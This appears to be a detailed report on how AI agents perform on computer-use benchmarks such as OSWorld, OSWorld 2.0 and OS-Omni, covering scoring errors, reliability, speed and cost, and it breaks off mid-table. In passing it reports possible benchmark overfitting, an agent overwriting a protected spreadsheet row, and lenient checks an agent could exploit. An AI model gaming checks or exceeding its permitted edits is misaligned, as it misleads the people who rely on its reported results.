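Two AI models reviewed the recorded screens and actions from every attempt and judged whether the agent had really failed. Two groups of people then judged 104 of the attempts without seeing the models' answers. These included all 74 attempts where the models disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure.

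The failure verdict was wrong in 23 cases, or 15.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 22%. In 16 of them, the agent had done the task correctly but the check had marked it as failed. In the other seven, the task was broken. On OSWorld alone, 10 of 57 failure verdicts were wrong, or 17.5%. One OSWorld task was about the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery information.

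If 17.5% of Claude Opus 5's failures on OSWorld were also wrong verdicts, its score would rise from 83.4% to about 86.3%. The true correction could be larger or smaller, because Dong and colleagues studied other agents. Stronger agents may well have a higher share of wrong verdicts among their failures, since they solve more of the sound tasks but still can't pass the broken ones.

Among the 122 genuine failures in the audit, faulty planning and failure to check results were more common than errors in carrying out an action, such as a click in the wrong place.

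### Failed work scored as success

Checks can also be too lenient. Dong and colleagues looked only at recorded failures, so their audit doesn't measure how often this happens, but other sources give examples. In one OSWorld task, the user complains that a spreadsheet's cells are too big and asks the agent to zoom out a little. Epoch found that the check tests only whether the zoom level has fallen, so an agent that shrank the sheet to an unreadable 10% would pass.

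An agent can also pass the impossible tasks without deserving to. Before the repair, OSWorld classed some customisations of VS Code as impossible because the team hadn't thought of using an extension. An agent would have passed these tasks by giving up, and failed if it found the extension.

Because OSWorld checks only the end state, it can also miss mistakes along the way. Pillai and colleagues point out that an agent may misread the screen and still reach the goal. Damage elsewhere on the computer could go unnoticed too, unless the task's check covers it.

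These examples show that some passes are undeserved, but not how many. So the net effect of scoring errors on agents' results is unknown, although the one careful count favours the agents.

### Could the agents have practised?

Agents could do well on OSWorld without being better at using computers if they have already seen the test material, and almost all of it is public. Anyone can download the instructions, the checking functions and the files with the correct answers. OSWorld's website also links to recordings of every verified attempt.

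The virtual machines are usually connected to the internet, so an agent could in theory look up the answer during the test. Epoch knew of no agent that had done this, and rated the risk of contamination as medium. Dong and colleagues also warn that test material may enter a model's training data, but their audit didn't measure whether it had.

AI companies train models on similar work. XLANG Lab attributed the success of two leading models of 2025 mainly to large collections of recordings of people using computers. Training on such recordings is a normal way to teach a skill and needn't involve any of the test tasks. But it's unclear how well the skill carries over to programs and situations less like OSWorld.

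### OSWorld-Pro

The best evidence on that question comes from *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on 305 new tasks. These take more steps than OSWorld's tasks and involve an average of 3.45 programs, compared with 1.34. Some use rarely tested programs, and 79 run on unusual versions of Linux or with unusual graphical interfaces.

OSWorld-Pro also scores the work differently. Each task has about nine subgoals, and the later ones depend on the earlier ones. A task counts as complete if the agent achieves every subgoal that is possible. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judges the whole trajectory, not just the final state. Its judgments matched those of human annotators on 94.1% of subgoals, while a second human reviewer's matched the annotators' on 95.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models tested, but it scored four other models higher than itself.

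Claude Opus 5 completed 75.7% of the tasks, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. The earlier Claude Opus 4.8 did best, at 77.7%. The tasks are different from OSWorld's and harder, so the drop of almost eight points doesn't measure how many false passes step-by-step scoring would find on OSWorld. Wang and colleagues list no success rate for people, so these results don't show whether a person would do better or worse.

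A model trained only to pass OSWorld would probably show a much bigger drop. That is roughly what happened to MiniMax M3, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax that anyone can download. It scored 75.2% on OSWorld, above the human baseline, but only 28.9% on OSWorld-Pro. It often missed basic targets, such as the button that closes a window.

Unfamiliar versions of Linux explain only part of this. M3 completed 10.1% of the tasks on unusual systems, but it also completed only 40.2% of those that tested less common programs. Its training may have prepared it for OSWorld's particular tasks, or it may do badly on longer ones, and these results don't show which. Either way, M3's OSWorld score was a poor guide to its performance elsewhere. Claude Opus 5's score was a fairly good guide, and it completed 74.7% of the tasks on unusual systems, almost the same as its overall score.

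The results also bear on a common worry that small error rates multiply over long tasks. Wang and colleagues say that most OSWorld tasks amount to a single subgoal. If Opus 5 had an independent 83.4% chance of completing each subgoal, it would complete nine in a row only about 20% of the time. It completed more than 75% of tasks with about nine subgoals. One reason may be that subgoals are easier than OSWorld tasks. Another may be that many of the model's failures on OSWorld come from a limited number of faulty or ambiguous tasks rather than a steady risk of error.

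Scoring the steps shows differences that pass/fail scores miss. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed nearly the same share of tasks, 74.8% and 75.7%. But Sol achieved 93.1% of the possible subgoals and Opus 5 only 85.6%, so Sol tended to get further before it failed. In one task, Opus 5 eventually achieved every subgoal but spent 59 steps in a row on actions unrelated to the goal, which a check of the final state would not have shown.

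### Better than which people?

Agents have outscored students who were beginners and who took the test before it was repaired. If 17.5% of the students' recorded failures were successes wrongly marked as failures, the same share as for agents on OSWorld, the human baseline would rise from 72.36% to about 77%. The correction could be larger, because the unrepaired test had more faults.

People who use these programs every day would presumably do better still, but even a perfect worker would lose points on tasks with a wrong answer key. If about a tenth of the tasks have serious errors, and most of those errors reject correct work, the highest score anyone could fairly earn would be not much above 90%. The best agents are already close to that. On short tasks of this kind, they may therefore be about as good as a competent user, but OSWorld doesn't provide evidence that they are better. That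 is still a great change from 2024, when the best agent passed one task in eight.

The OSWorld scores support part of what Amodei said about computer use. Operating ordinary programs was a serious obstacle for agents when they scored 15%, and it is a much smaller one now. The scores don't show that agents have reached the "point of reliability" he mentioned, because most of the verified results come from a single run through the tasks.

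The result does even less to support Musk's claim about "anything that a human with access to a computer could do". The accountant's month-end reconciliation includes many steps that resemble OSWorld tasks, such as opening a statement, copying a column or sorting a list. But she also has to keep track of dozens of payments, work out which differences matter and decide when she has explained them all. An agent could score 100% on OSWorld without ever doing this. Partly for that reason, XLANG Lab built a successor with much longer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* says the lab also replaced the pass/fail score because it is too coarse for long workflows.

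## How do agents do on longer tasks and on other platforms?

Agents do much worse on long tasks than on the short ones in the original OSWorld. A typical task in OSWorld 2.0 (June 2026) takes a person more than an hour and a half. In the first tests, the best agent completed about a fifth of the tasks, and by late November the best score on the leaderboard was 44%. Results also depend heavily on the operating system. In OS-Omni, a November 2026 benchmark with much shorter tasks on six platforms, the best agents beat people on Linux but were more than 25 points behind them on Apple's macOS and iOS.

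### What is in OSWorld 2.0?

The original OSWorld benchmark mostly tested single operations, whereas the 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* are complete pieces of work. In one, the agent has to fill in an accountant's purchase order following rules a manager posted in a chat. In others, it has to apply for a visa document, rebuild a metal bracket in design software from an engineering drawing, or black out every spider in a video of a computer game.

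The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as in the original, and 69.6% of the tasks take more than an hour. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls (requests for an action, such as a click or a command) per task, compared with about 30 on the original. Each task has about 27 checks on average.

XLANG Lab chose long tasks whose parts depend on each other, rather than tasks that repeat the same step. The facts an agent needs may be in an old email, a bank record or a form that the user submitted months ago, and the instruction often doesn't say which. About 65% of the tasks require at least two programs or websites.

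The lab runs its own 31 websites to avoid the website problems that had broken some of the original tasks. Many imitate well-known services, such as MailHub for Gmail, TeamChat for Slack and VaultBank for online banking. Every attempt starts with the same emails and transactions, and the checking scripts can read exactly what the agent has left behind. The invented names also reduce the risk that an agent closes a tab and goes to the real Gmail by mistake.

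In ten tasks, new emails or chat messages arrive while the agent is working and change the requirements. In six tasks, which may overlap with those ten, the agent has to notice that something is missing or wrong and ask the user about it. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, plays the user and answers only from facts that the lab prepared for that task.

### A claim that nearly succeeded

One task is a much longer version of the one with the restaurant receipt. A researcher who attended an AI conference and gave a talk at Stanford University wants to claim back the registration fee, flights and accommodation. The instruction mentions a policy document, an inbox with the receipts, a bank account for checking the charges and a previous expense report with the researcher's personal details.

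*OSWorld 2.0* follows one agent through this task, which took it 493 steps:

1. By step 9 it has read the policy, which gives an account code for each kind of expense (10120 for conference airfare, for example).
2. At step 10 it turns to the inbox. One receipt, for four nights in a rented flat, lists $461.50 a night, a service fee of $260.61 and taxes of $247.38. The agent needs the total, $2,353.99.
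3. At step 139 it opens the old expense report to find the employee number and cost centre, which appear nowhere else.
4. At step 249 it filters the bank transactions and finds two flights and two stays to match against the receipts.
5. At step 274 it runs a short program that puts pictures of the evidence into three documents.
6. From step 290 it fills in the claim, with five lines of expenses, attaches the documents, chooses an approver and submits.

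The submitted claim looked complete but scored 0.76. The agent got the location for the daily allowance wrong, and the attachments lacked a few images. XLANG Lab attributes the lost points to the difficulty of reading exact policy rules and following them over 490 steps. Claude Opus 4.7 lost points on the same kinds of detail.

This attempt scores zero on binary success. The researcher would have to go back to the policy and the receipts to find the errors before the finance department does, and that is a large part of the original job.

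### The first results

Claude Opus 4.8 did best in the June tests, completing 20.6% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%. The leading agents had scored 79% to 83% on the original OSWorld. MiniMax M3, which had beaten the human baseline on the original OSWorld, completed 4.6% of the tasks in the June tests.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 made similar progress overall, with partial scores of about 49%, but Opus 4.7 completed five or six more tasks.

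Allowing agents more steps helped only up to a point. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard gives scores for limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps. GPT-5.5 completed 13% of the tasks at each limit. Opus 4.7, taking one action per step, completed 4.6% at 150, 13% at 300 and 13.9% at 500.

### Does success fall as tasks get longer?

XLANG Lab sorted the tasks by how long they take a person and counted how many each agent completed. The table doesn't include Opus 4.8 or any later model.

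| Time for a person | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Success clearly falls as tasks get longer, although each group contains few tasks. A score of 4.8% is one task out of 21. An agent that fails all 17 of the longest tasks could still have a true success rate of up to about 16% on similar tasks.

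Length can't be the whole explanation, though. GPT-5.5 completed only 24% of the shortest group, and some of those tasks take a person less than half an hour. XLANG Lab also averaged five models' partial scores on each task that takes a person under 30 minutes. The average was above 70% on only 11.1% of these tasks and below 30% on 44.4%.

Some tasks that are quick for people are hard for agents. One cause is that the screen can change before an agent acts, as when it has to close an advertisement that keeps moving around a hotel booking site. Agents also struggle to judge whether an edited video looks right. The lab notes that in earlier research on software tasks, by contrast, success depended mainly on how long the work took people.

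### What goes wrong?

The agents in these tests could usually operate the programs and write code. XLANG Lab found that they failed mainly because they lost track of what they had to do or didn't check whether they had done it.

In the purchase-order task, for example, the manager's rules include a $1,000 limit on hardware. While the agent works through the requests, a message arrives making an exception for a camera. Later the manager raises the hardware limit to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier, so the agent has to go back and correct rows that were right when it filled them in.

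Three models got this wrong in different ways. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet in order but missed a late approval for a software purchase. MiniMax M3 missed the same approval and changed a row it should have left alone. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote the protected row instead of adding the approved purchases. An agent doing the accountant's month-end reconciliation could likewise miss a change if the bank corrected a payment while the agent was halfway through.

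Agents also sometimes guess when they should ask. In the visa task, the applicant must prove she has $18,000, but her bank certificate shows only $12,000. In June, weaker agents submitted the application without asking for more evidence, while Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall, asked for a new certificate and checked it before submitting.

Other agents forgot requirements in the original instruction, such as a file format or a file-naming rule. Many also stopped too soon. An analysis of the attempts found that GPT-5.5 stopped with important work undone or not checked enough on 83% of tasks, and Opus 4.7 on 80%. The step limit was a serious obstacle for GPT-5.5 on only one task in 108. GPT-5.5 itself classified the attempts, using reports on each one, and people then verified its labels.

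On average, the agents spent only 9.8% of their activity checking results, and every model spent less than 7% recovering from or repairing mistakes. More checking might have caught the missing images in the reimbursement claim, but it wouldn't help an agent that had misunderstood the policy, because it would check its work against the wrong rule.

XLANG Lab concludes that agents are weakest when they must find information they haven't been given directly and keep it up to date. The raw scores don't clearly support this. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each completed 30% of the ten tasks in which new messages arrive, well above their overall rates. They each completed only 9.1% of the tasks that involve learning a procedure from a tutorial or an earlier example.

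The lab instead based its conclusion on reading the trajectories and judging whether each agent reached a particular difficulty and failed because of it. This is useful because an agent can fail for an unrelated reason or avoid the difficulty altogether. GPT-5.5, for instance, passed a task based on a fast browser game by inserting a script that read the picture and pressed the keys. But the method depends on judgement, and most tasks combine several difficulties, so the examples are convincing evidence that these failures happen but weaker evidence about which kind matters most.

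### How would people do?

*OSWorld 2.0* gives no success rate for people. Two annotators completed each task to confirm that it was possible, but the paper doesn't report how many checks they passed on a first try. It is therefore unknown how far agents are behind people on this benchmark, or whether the best agents are still behind.

People would not score 100%. They would have to pass about 27 checks in a row, and people do make mistakes like claiming the wrong daily allowance on expense forms. Even on the much shorter tasks in OSWorld and OS-Omni, the people tested failed about a quarter of the time.

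The times are also rough estimates. Two annotators each gave a range for every task, such as 10 to 30 minutes, and the lab combined the midpoints. The annotators had often learned the software from tutorials, so a professional might be considerably faster.

Some of the agents' recorded failures may come from faults in the test. GPT-5.5, which labelled the attempts, flagged a possible mismatch between the agent's work and what the environment or the checks recorded in 46 of its own attempts and 43 of Opus 4.7's. The category is broad and includes expired sessions and missing files, and one attempt can have several labels. But in the visa task, Opus 4.7 lost points on an application it had handled properly because the check compared the answers incorrectly. The lab had people and several agents attempt every task beforehand to try to find such faults.

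The share of tasks completed also doesn't measure how much office work agents can do, because the tasks, though varied, aren't a representative sample. A small team of trained annotators produced about 90% of them, using online discussions, tutorials and their own work experience. Few office workers reconstruct brackets or edit videos, while many spend hours answering emails.

### Why 72.6% and 44% don't conflict

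Since June, AI companies and leaderboards have published OSWorld 2.0 scores ranging from about 20% to almost 78%. Much of this spread comes from different scoring rules and versions of the tasks.

The November figures in the table come from Snorkel AI's 23 November copy of the leaderboard. OpenAI published the three scores on the offline subset, which leaves out tasks that need internet access. The score for Claude Fable 5.1 comes from Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), a collection of official and company results.

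| Date | Model | Task set | Completed in full | Partial score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Full set, June release | 20.6% | 54.8% | XLANG Lab |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably Anthropic's modified tasks and grading | Not listed | 77.9% | Probably Anthropic |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Offline subset, August release | Not published | 72.6% | OpenAI |
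| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Offline subset, August release | Not published | 70.2% | The benchmark's authors, according to OpenAI |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Offline subset, August release | Not published | 65.7% | OpenAI |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5, higher entry | Leaderboard, release not given | 44.3% | 77.7% | Not stated |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5, lower entry | Leaderboard, release not given | 31.4% | 68.3% | Not stated |
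| November 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | Leaderboard, release not given | 39.3% | 69.6% | Not stated |
| November 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Leaderboard, release not given | 27.3% | 62.7% | Not stated |

Astra's 72.6% is a partial score, while Opus 5's 44% is its binary success rate. Epoch AI puts only the second kind of figure on its chart of OSWorld 2.0 results, but OpenAI's announcement gives only the first. The two are related as follows:

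partial score = share completed + (share not completed × average credit on those tasks)

In its higher leaderboard entry, Opus 5 completed 44.3% of the tasks and earned about 60% of the credit on the rest, for a partial score of about 77.7% (44.3% + 55.7% × 60%). That is higher than Astra's 72.6%, although Opus 5's completion rate is much lower than that figure.

The five leaderboard entries with partial scores above 68% allow a rough estimate of Astra's missing figure. They earned between 50% and 60% of the credit on the tasks they didn't complete. If Astra did the same, it completed between 31% and 45% of the offline tasks, so it could be ahead of Opus 5 or behind it.

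OpenAI's own table compares them more fairly, because it gives partial scores for both on the same subset. Astra leads there by 2.4 points, which is small for a benchmark of about a hundred tasks.

Yutori doesn't explain how Fable 5.1's score of 77.9% was obtained. It probably comes from Anthropic's system card for the model (its report on the model's abilities and risks), and OpenAI notes that Anthropic used modified tasks and grading there. Anthropic may have had good reasons to change the tasks, such as repairing faults, but if so, the score can't be used to tell whether Fable 5.1 is better than Astra.

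The 44% is also somewhat uncertain. The leaderboard lists Opus 5 twice at the same level of reasoning effort, with scores of 44.3% and 31.4%, without explanation. It also lists two scores at each of the other four levels, which suggests two rounds of tests under different conditions. The exact score, 44.33%, doesn't match a whole number of tasks out of 108, since 47 tasks would be 43.5% and 48 would be 44.4%. It matches 43 out of 97, so the test may have left out some tasks.

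XLANG Lab warns that scores are comparable only within one release of the benchmark, because it corrects tasks and websites between releases. The rise from 20.6% in June to 44.3% in November may therefore partly reflect changes in the test. Still, even the lower entry for Opus 5 is 1.5 times the best result in June, which is fast improvement for five months. Astra, Fable 5.1 and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 had no entries on the November leaderboard, so the best current agent may do better than 44%.

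### Are agents equally good on every platform?

OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0 both run on Linux, which few office workers use. OS-Omni tests whether agents can do similar work on other platforms. Shen and colleagues wrote 300 tasks for it, 48 for each of six platforms and 12 that combine a desktop computer with an Android phone. Agents can act only through the screen, so OS-Omni scores depend more directly on how well they use it than OSWorld 2.0 scores do.

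The table gives the share of tasks completed by people and by the three best models, which include Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

| Platform | People | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 78.4% | 62.5% | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Linux | 74.6% | 85.4% | 89.6% | 95.8% |
| macOS | 79.8% | 54.2% | 50.0% | 39.6% |
| iOS | 75.2% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 18.8% |
| Android | 72.6% | 81.3% | 77.1% | 66.7% |
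| Web | 76.9% | 70.8% | 87.5% | 81.3% |
| Desktop with phone | 83.3% | 83.3% | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| Average of the seven rows | 77.3% | 68.5% | 66.1% | 58.6% |

Opus 5.5 has the best average, but that average gives the set of 12 combined tasks as much weight as each platform's set of 48. In total, Astra completed 201 tasks and Opus 5.5 completed 200, so they are effectively level.

People did about equally well on every platform, which suggests that the tasks are similarly difficult across platforms. All three agents beat people on Linux, but the best of them trailed people by 25.6 points on macOS and 33.5 points on iOS. The web tasks run in a browser on Ubuntu, so the agents' good results there don't show that they can work outside Linux.

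The difference matters for claims about office work because Windows accounts for about 61% of desktop web traffic worldwide, macOS for 15% and Linux for 3%, according to figures that Shen and colleagues cite. Weighting the three desktop rows by these shares gives Astra about 64% and people about 78%. This 14-point gap is wider than the one in the overall average, but it may overstate the problem for people who work mostly in a browser.

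Shen and colleagues don't establish why agents do so much better on Linux. One plausible reason is that agents get more practice on it. Linux is free to copy, so AI companies can train an agent on thousands of virtual machines at once, whereas macOS and iOS require Apple hardware. The best-known benchmark also runs on Linux, which gives companies a reason to concentrate on Linux. The results for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, fit this explanation. It completed 68.8% of the Linux tasks but only 6.3% of the Windows tasks and 8.3% of the macOS tasks.

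The weaker models' scores may understate their ability. Alibaba claims 86.1% on OSWorld for Qwen3.8-Max, but the model completed 6.3% of OS-Omni's Linux tasks. The two benchmarks use different tasks, but a gap that large suggests that the harness or the required action format didn't suit the model.

### Many steps, but only a few minutes

OS-Omni's tasks take many steps but little time. On the five platforms where Shen and colleagues measured this, people needed an average of 67.54 steps and 200.97 seconds per task. The median OSWorld 2.0 task takes nearly 30 times as long.

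Even within OS-Omni, the number of steps can be a misleading guide to how long a task takes people. The macOS tasks required the most steps, about 89, but took people the least time, about 165 seconds. The Android tasks required about 46 steps and took 207 seconds. People can type and click through many steps in familiar menus with little thought, but they may take several minutes over a single step such as comparing two bank records.

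The agents' scores of nearly 70% on OS-Omni are therefore compatible with much lower scores on OSWorld 2.0. Agents can also lose track of their work within a few minutes. In one banking task, an agent submitted the same transfer twice. In a travel task, another made five confirmed bookings, but one was a duplicate and a booking the user needed was missing. In both cases the screen would have shown a successful transaction.

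Shen and colleagues built 18 applications for the benchmark, including the banking and travel programs, and 180 of the 300 tasks (60%) use them. They can therefore test payments without moving real money and start every attempt with the same data. Agents also can't have practised on these programs before. But a purpose-built shop is probably tidier than a real one, with fewer advertisements, login problems and unexpected changes, so success in it doesn't guarantee success on a commercial site.

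### Repetitive work

Much office work is repetitive, such as entering a pile of receipts or marking a class's exam papers. It seems ideal for an agent, since the procedure stays the same and people find it tedious. In *OS-Marathon*, Wu, Ai and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 100 such tasks, most of which take roughly 50 to 200 steps.

The best agent listed, which used GPT-5.4, scored lower than people in all five types of work. It came closest on business expenses, with 82.9% against 93.3% for people on the first of the paper's two measures. On education tasks such as marking, it scored 57.8% against 84.4%. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, so newer models may have narrowed the gap.

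Repetitive tasks are hard for agents because mistakes carry forward. Entering one receipt in the wrong field can displace the next entry, and the total will be wrong even if every later receipt is correct. Wu and colleagues tried giving each receipt or exam paper to a separate agent, with another program to coordinate them. This didn't solve the problem, because errors still passed from one agent to the next.

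The agent did better when a person first demonstrated the procedure on a few items and the researchers turned the recording into a structured guide it could use for the rest. This only partly addresses Patel's complaint that he can't coach a model as he would a new employee, since somebody still has to record a demonstration for each kind of work.

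## How reliable, fast and cheap is an agent compared with a person?

On short tasks, the best agents now get nearly the same result every time, take about as long as a beginner and cost less than a dollar. On tasks that take a person more than an hour, they are several times faster but fail more than half the time. Whether they save money on those tasks depends largely on how long it takes to check the result.

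### What an average hides

Most benchmark scores come from one run through the tasks or from an average of several runs. An employer who gives an agent the same task every week also needs to know whether it will succeed next week if it succeeded this week. Researchers measure this with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k separate attempts at the same task, averaged across a benchmark's tasks. A more common measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

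The table shows three imaginary agents with the same average score and their results over five attempts.

| How the agent's successes are spread | Average | All five succeed (pass^5) | At least one succeeds (pass@5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 75% of the time | 75% | 24% | 99.9% |
| Half the tasks always succeed and half succeed 50% of the time | 75% | 52% | 98% |
| Three quarters of the tasks always succeed and the rest never do | 75% | 75% | 75% |

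In the second row, for example, the tasks that always succeed contribute 50%, and the others contribute half of 0.5^5, or about 1.6%.

An agent that fails a quarter of its tasks needs less checking if it always fails the same ones, because an office would soon learn not to give it those. If it had a 75% chance of success on every task, somebody would have to check all of its work.

Researchers estimate pass^k by running an agent n times on each task and counting the successes, c. The estimate for each task is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes, which is C(c,k)/C(n,k). If an agent succeeds in four out of five attempts at a task, six of the ten possible pairs of attempts contain two successes, so pass^2 for that task is 60%.

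### Do small errors multiply?

A longer task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the task, its chance of completing an n-step task is 0.99^n. That chance is 74% for 30 steps, about the number Claude Opus 4.7 needed on a typical OSWorld task, and 4% for 318 steps, the model's average on OSWorld 2.0.

Real results are somewhat better than this model predicts. An agent that completes 80% of 30-step tasks, roughly what the leading agents managed on OSWorld at the time, must get about 99.3% of steps right. At that rate it would complete about 9% of 318-step tasks, but Opus 4.7 completed 14% to 18% of OSWorld 2.0, depending on the harness. The shorter tasks in OSWorld 2.0 may explain part of the difference by raising the average.

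The model is too simple, partly because an agent can notice a mistake and repair it. If an agent that errs on one step in a hundred repaired nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in a thousand would do lasting damage, and its chance of finishing 318 steps would rise from 4% to 73%.

Steps also differ in difficulty. An agent almost never fails to open a folder, but it often chooses the wrong daily allowance from a travel policy. Suppose a task includes five hard decisions, and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time and never fails at anything else. The agent will succeed 59% of the time, whether the task has 30 steps or 318. This may be one reason Claude Opus 5 did far better on the multi-part tasks of OSWorld-Pro than simple multiplication would suggest.

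The length of task an agent can handle depends on the success rate required. METR, a research organisation that measures this, gives separate figures for 50% and 80% success.

### The same task, ten times

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (April 2026), Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues tested how consistently agents succeed when they repeat the same task, using 361 tasks from OSWorld. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-5 attempted every task ten times in the Agent S3 harness. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks but all ten times on only about 36%, so its results varied between attempts on roughly 42%.

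The main experiments used three attempts per task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average success rate of 70.2% and completed 61.2% of the tasks on all three attempts. If its chance of success had been 70.2% on every task, it would have completed only about 35% of them on all three attempts. So its successes were concentrated on certain tasks, as in the second row of the table above.

The researchers then looked for the causes of the inconsistency by changing one condition at a time. For each change, they counted the tasks that an agent newly completed on all three attempts and subtracted the tasks that it no longer completed on all three.

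A language model normally chooses its words partly at random. When the researchers removed this randomness from three smaller, downloadable models, OpenCUA and UI-TARS-1.5 became consistent on a net 20 and 19 more tasks, respectively, but a version of Qwen3-VL became consistent on 20 fewer. All three still succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Making the agent follow a plan written in advance didn't reliably help either.

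Small changes to a computer's settings can also make an agent less reliable. When the researchers changed the wallpaper, cursor size, icon style, time zone and position of the row of program icons, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed on all three attempts fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5 also did slightly worse, though chance could explain that, and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, hardly changed. Computers in a real office differ in many more ways.

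Unclear instructions can also make an agent unreliable. A request to make Times New Roman the default font could mean the default for the open document or for every new one. GPT-5 changed it for the open document, but OSWorld's check required changing it for new ones. When asked to add a note to a slide, Kimi K2.5 attached a comment, but the check required speaker notes. An agent that chooses different reasonable interpretations on different runs will pass only some of the time.

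To measure the effect, the researchers had GPT-5 rewrite each instruction to include whatever the check required. They corrected 25 of the new versions by hand, because 20 made the task impossible and five gave away the answer. In a separate experiment, an AI model played the user and explained what was wrong after each failed attempt.

An agent may also solve a clear task in several ways, some less reliable than others. The researchers compared an agent's successful and failed attempts at the same task, turned the differences into advice and a plan, and gave these to the agent for its next attempts.

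The table shows how often each model completed a task on all three attempts. With retries, an attempt counts as successful if the agent completes the task within five extra tries.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Clearer instructions and two rounds of advice | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |
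| Up to five retries, told only that it had failed | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Up to five retries, told what was wrong | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

All three models did better when told what was wrong, and this helped more than simply asking them to try again. Advice drawn from earlier attempts helped GPT-5 most and didn't help Claude. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect that Claude didn't benefit because it often works by writing code, which can change things that don't appear on the screen, and the program that compared its attempts missed those changes.

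These gains probably overstate what an office could achieve, because the rewritten instructions drew on the checking scripts and the advice relied on knowing which attempts had actually succeeded. Some of the rewriting also corrected for faulty checks rather than unclear instructions. In one task, the user asks for the addresses of five self-service machines, but the check accepts only three, so the rewritten version asks for three. A worker could still clear up some confusion, such as what she meant by "default font", if the agent asked her.

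### Newer agents are more consistent

The April study used models that are now several generations old. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a September study mainly about speed and cost, also tested GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 OSWorld tasks. Astra ran on a low reasoning setting, which makes the model think less before it acts. It completed 42 tasks on all five attempts, two on four attempts and six on none.

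The agent completed 84% of tasks on all five attempts (its pass^5), close to its average success rate of 87.2%. If it had an 87.2% chance on every task, it would have completed only about half of them five times in a row. Retrying made almost no difference, as only 88% of tasks were completed at least once in five attempts. Some of the six tasks it never completed may be faulty, since Epoch AI found serious errors in about a tenth of OSWorld's tasks.

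Astra also got the same results in different ways. When asked to tidy a column of film titles in a spreadsheet, it succeeded every time. In its slowest attempt it entered formulas row by row, which took seven rounds of actions, while in its fastest it filled the whole column at once, which took two.

This is much better than GPT-5's results in April, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. Aggarwal and colleagues used 50 short tasks from a pool of 295 that they had screened for dependence on the internet, which removes one source of variation.

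Agents are less consistent on questions that need more judgement. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark* has 80 questions that a business analyst might face, to be answered from spreadsheets and documents. In one, the agent must work out from expenditure reports how much California's Medicaid health programme spent on medical transport, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). An agent gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly on all five attempts. Artificial Analysis chose this rule because businesses that hand over such work need the right answer every time.

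OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 and reported that it answered 62.5% of the questions (50 out of 80) correctly all five times, which was the best result on the leaderboard. Inkling 2 Small had the highest average on single attempts, 71.3%, but it answered at most 61.3% of the questions correctly all five times, so a company choosing a model by its average would have picked the less reliable one.

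Neither the April study nor the September one had people repeat the same task, so it is hard to say how people would compare with agents. People usually find a form easier to fill in the second time, whereas agents in these tests start each attempt with no memory of the last one. But people also get tired and careless.

### Speed

In 2025, an agent could take many times longer than a person to do a simple office task. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, timed Agent S2 on 37 OSWorld tasks. The agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which they thought should take a typical user less than 30 seconds. It took more than 40 minutes to set up a restricted user account.

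The agent spent 75% to 94% of its time waiting for the model to plan the next step or review the last one, and very little of it clicking and typing. Later steps could take three times as long as early ones, because the harness sent the model the whole history at every step.

Agents also took more steps than they needed. Two graduate students worked out an efficient route through each of OSWorld's 369 tasks, and even the leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. Part of the waste came from checking the screen after every action. Tasks in LibreOffice's spreadsheet program took an average of 13.6 actions, which a person could do in an average of 5.9 groups, checking the screen only between groups.

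By September 2026 the best agents had largely closed the gap with people on short tasks. Aggarwal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested models on 50 tasks from OSWorld and 52 from OSWorld 2.0. They ran every model on identical virtual machines and timed it from when it received the instruction to when it stopped. The table shows average scores, times and model costs per task. Scores on both benchmarks include partial credit.

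| Model and reasoning setting | OSWorld score | Time | Cost | OSWorld 2.0 score | Time | Cost |
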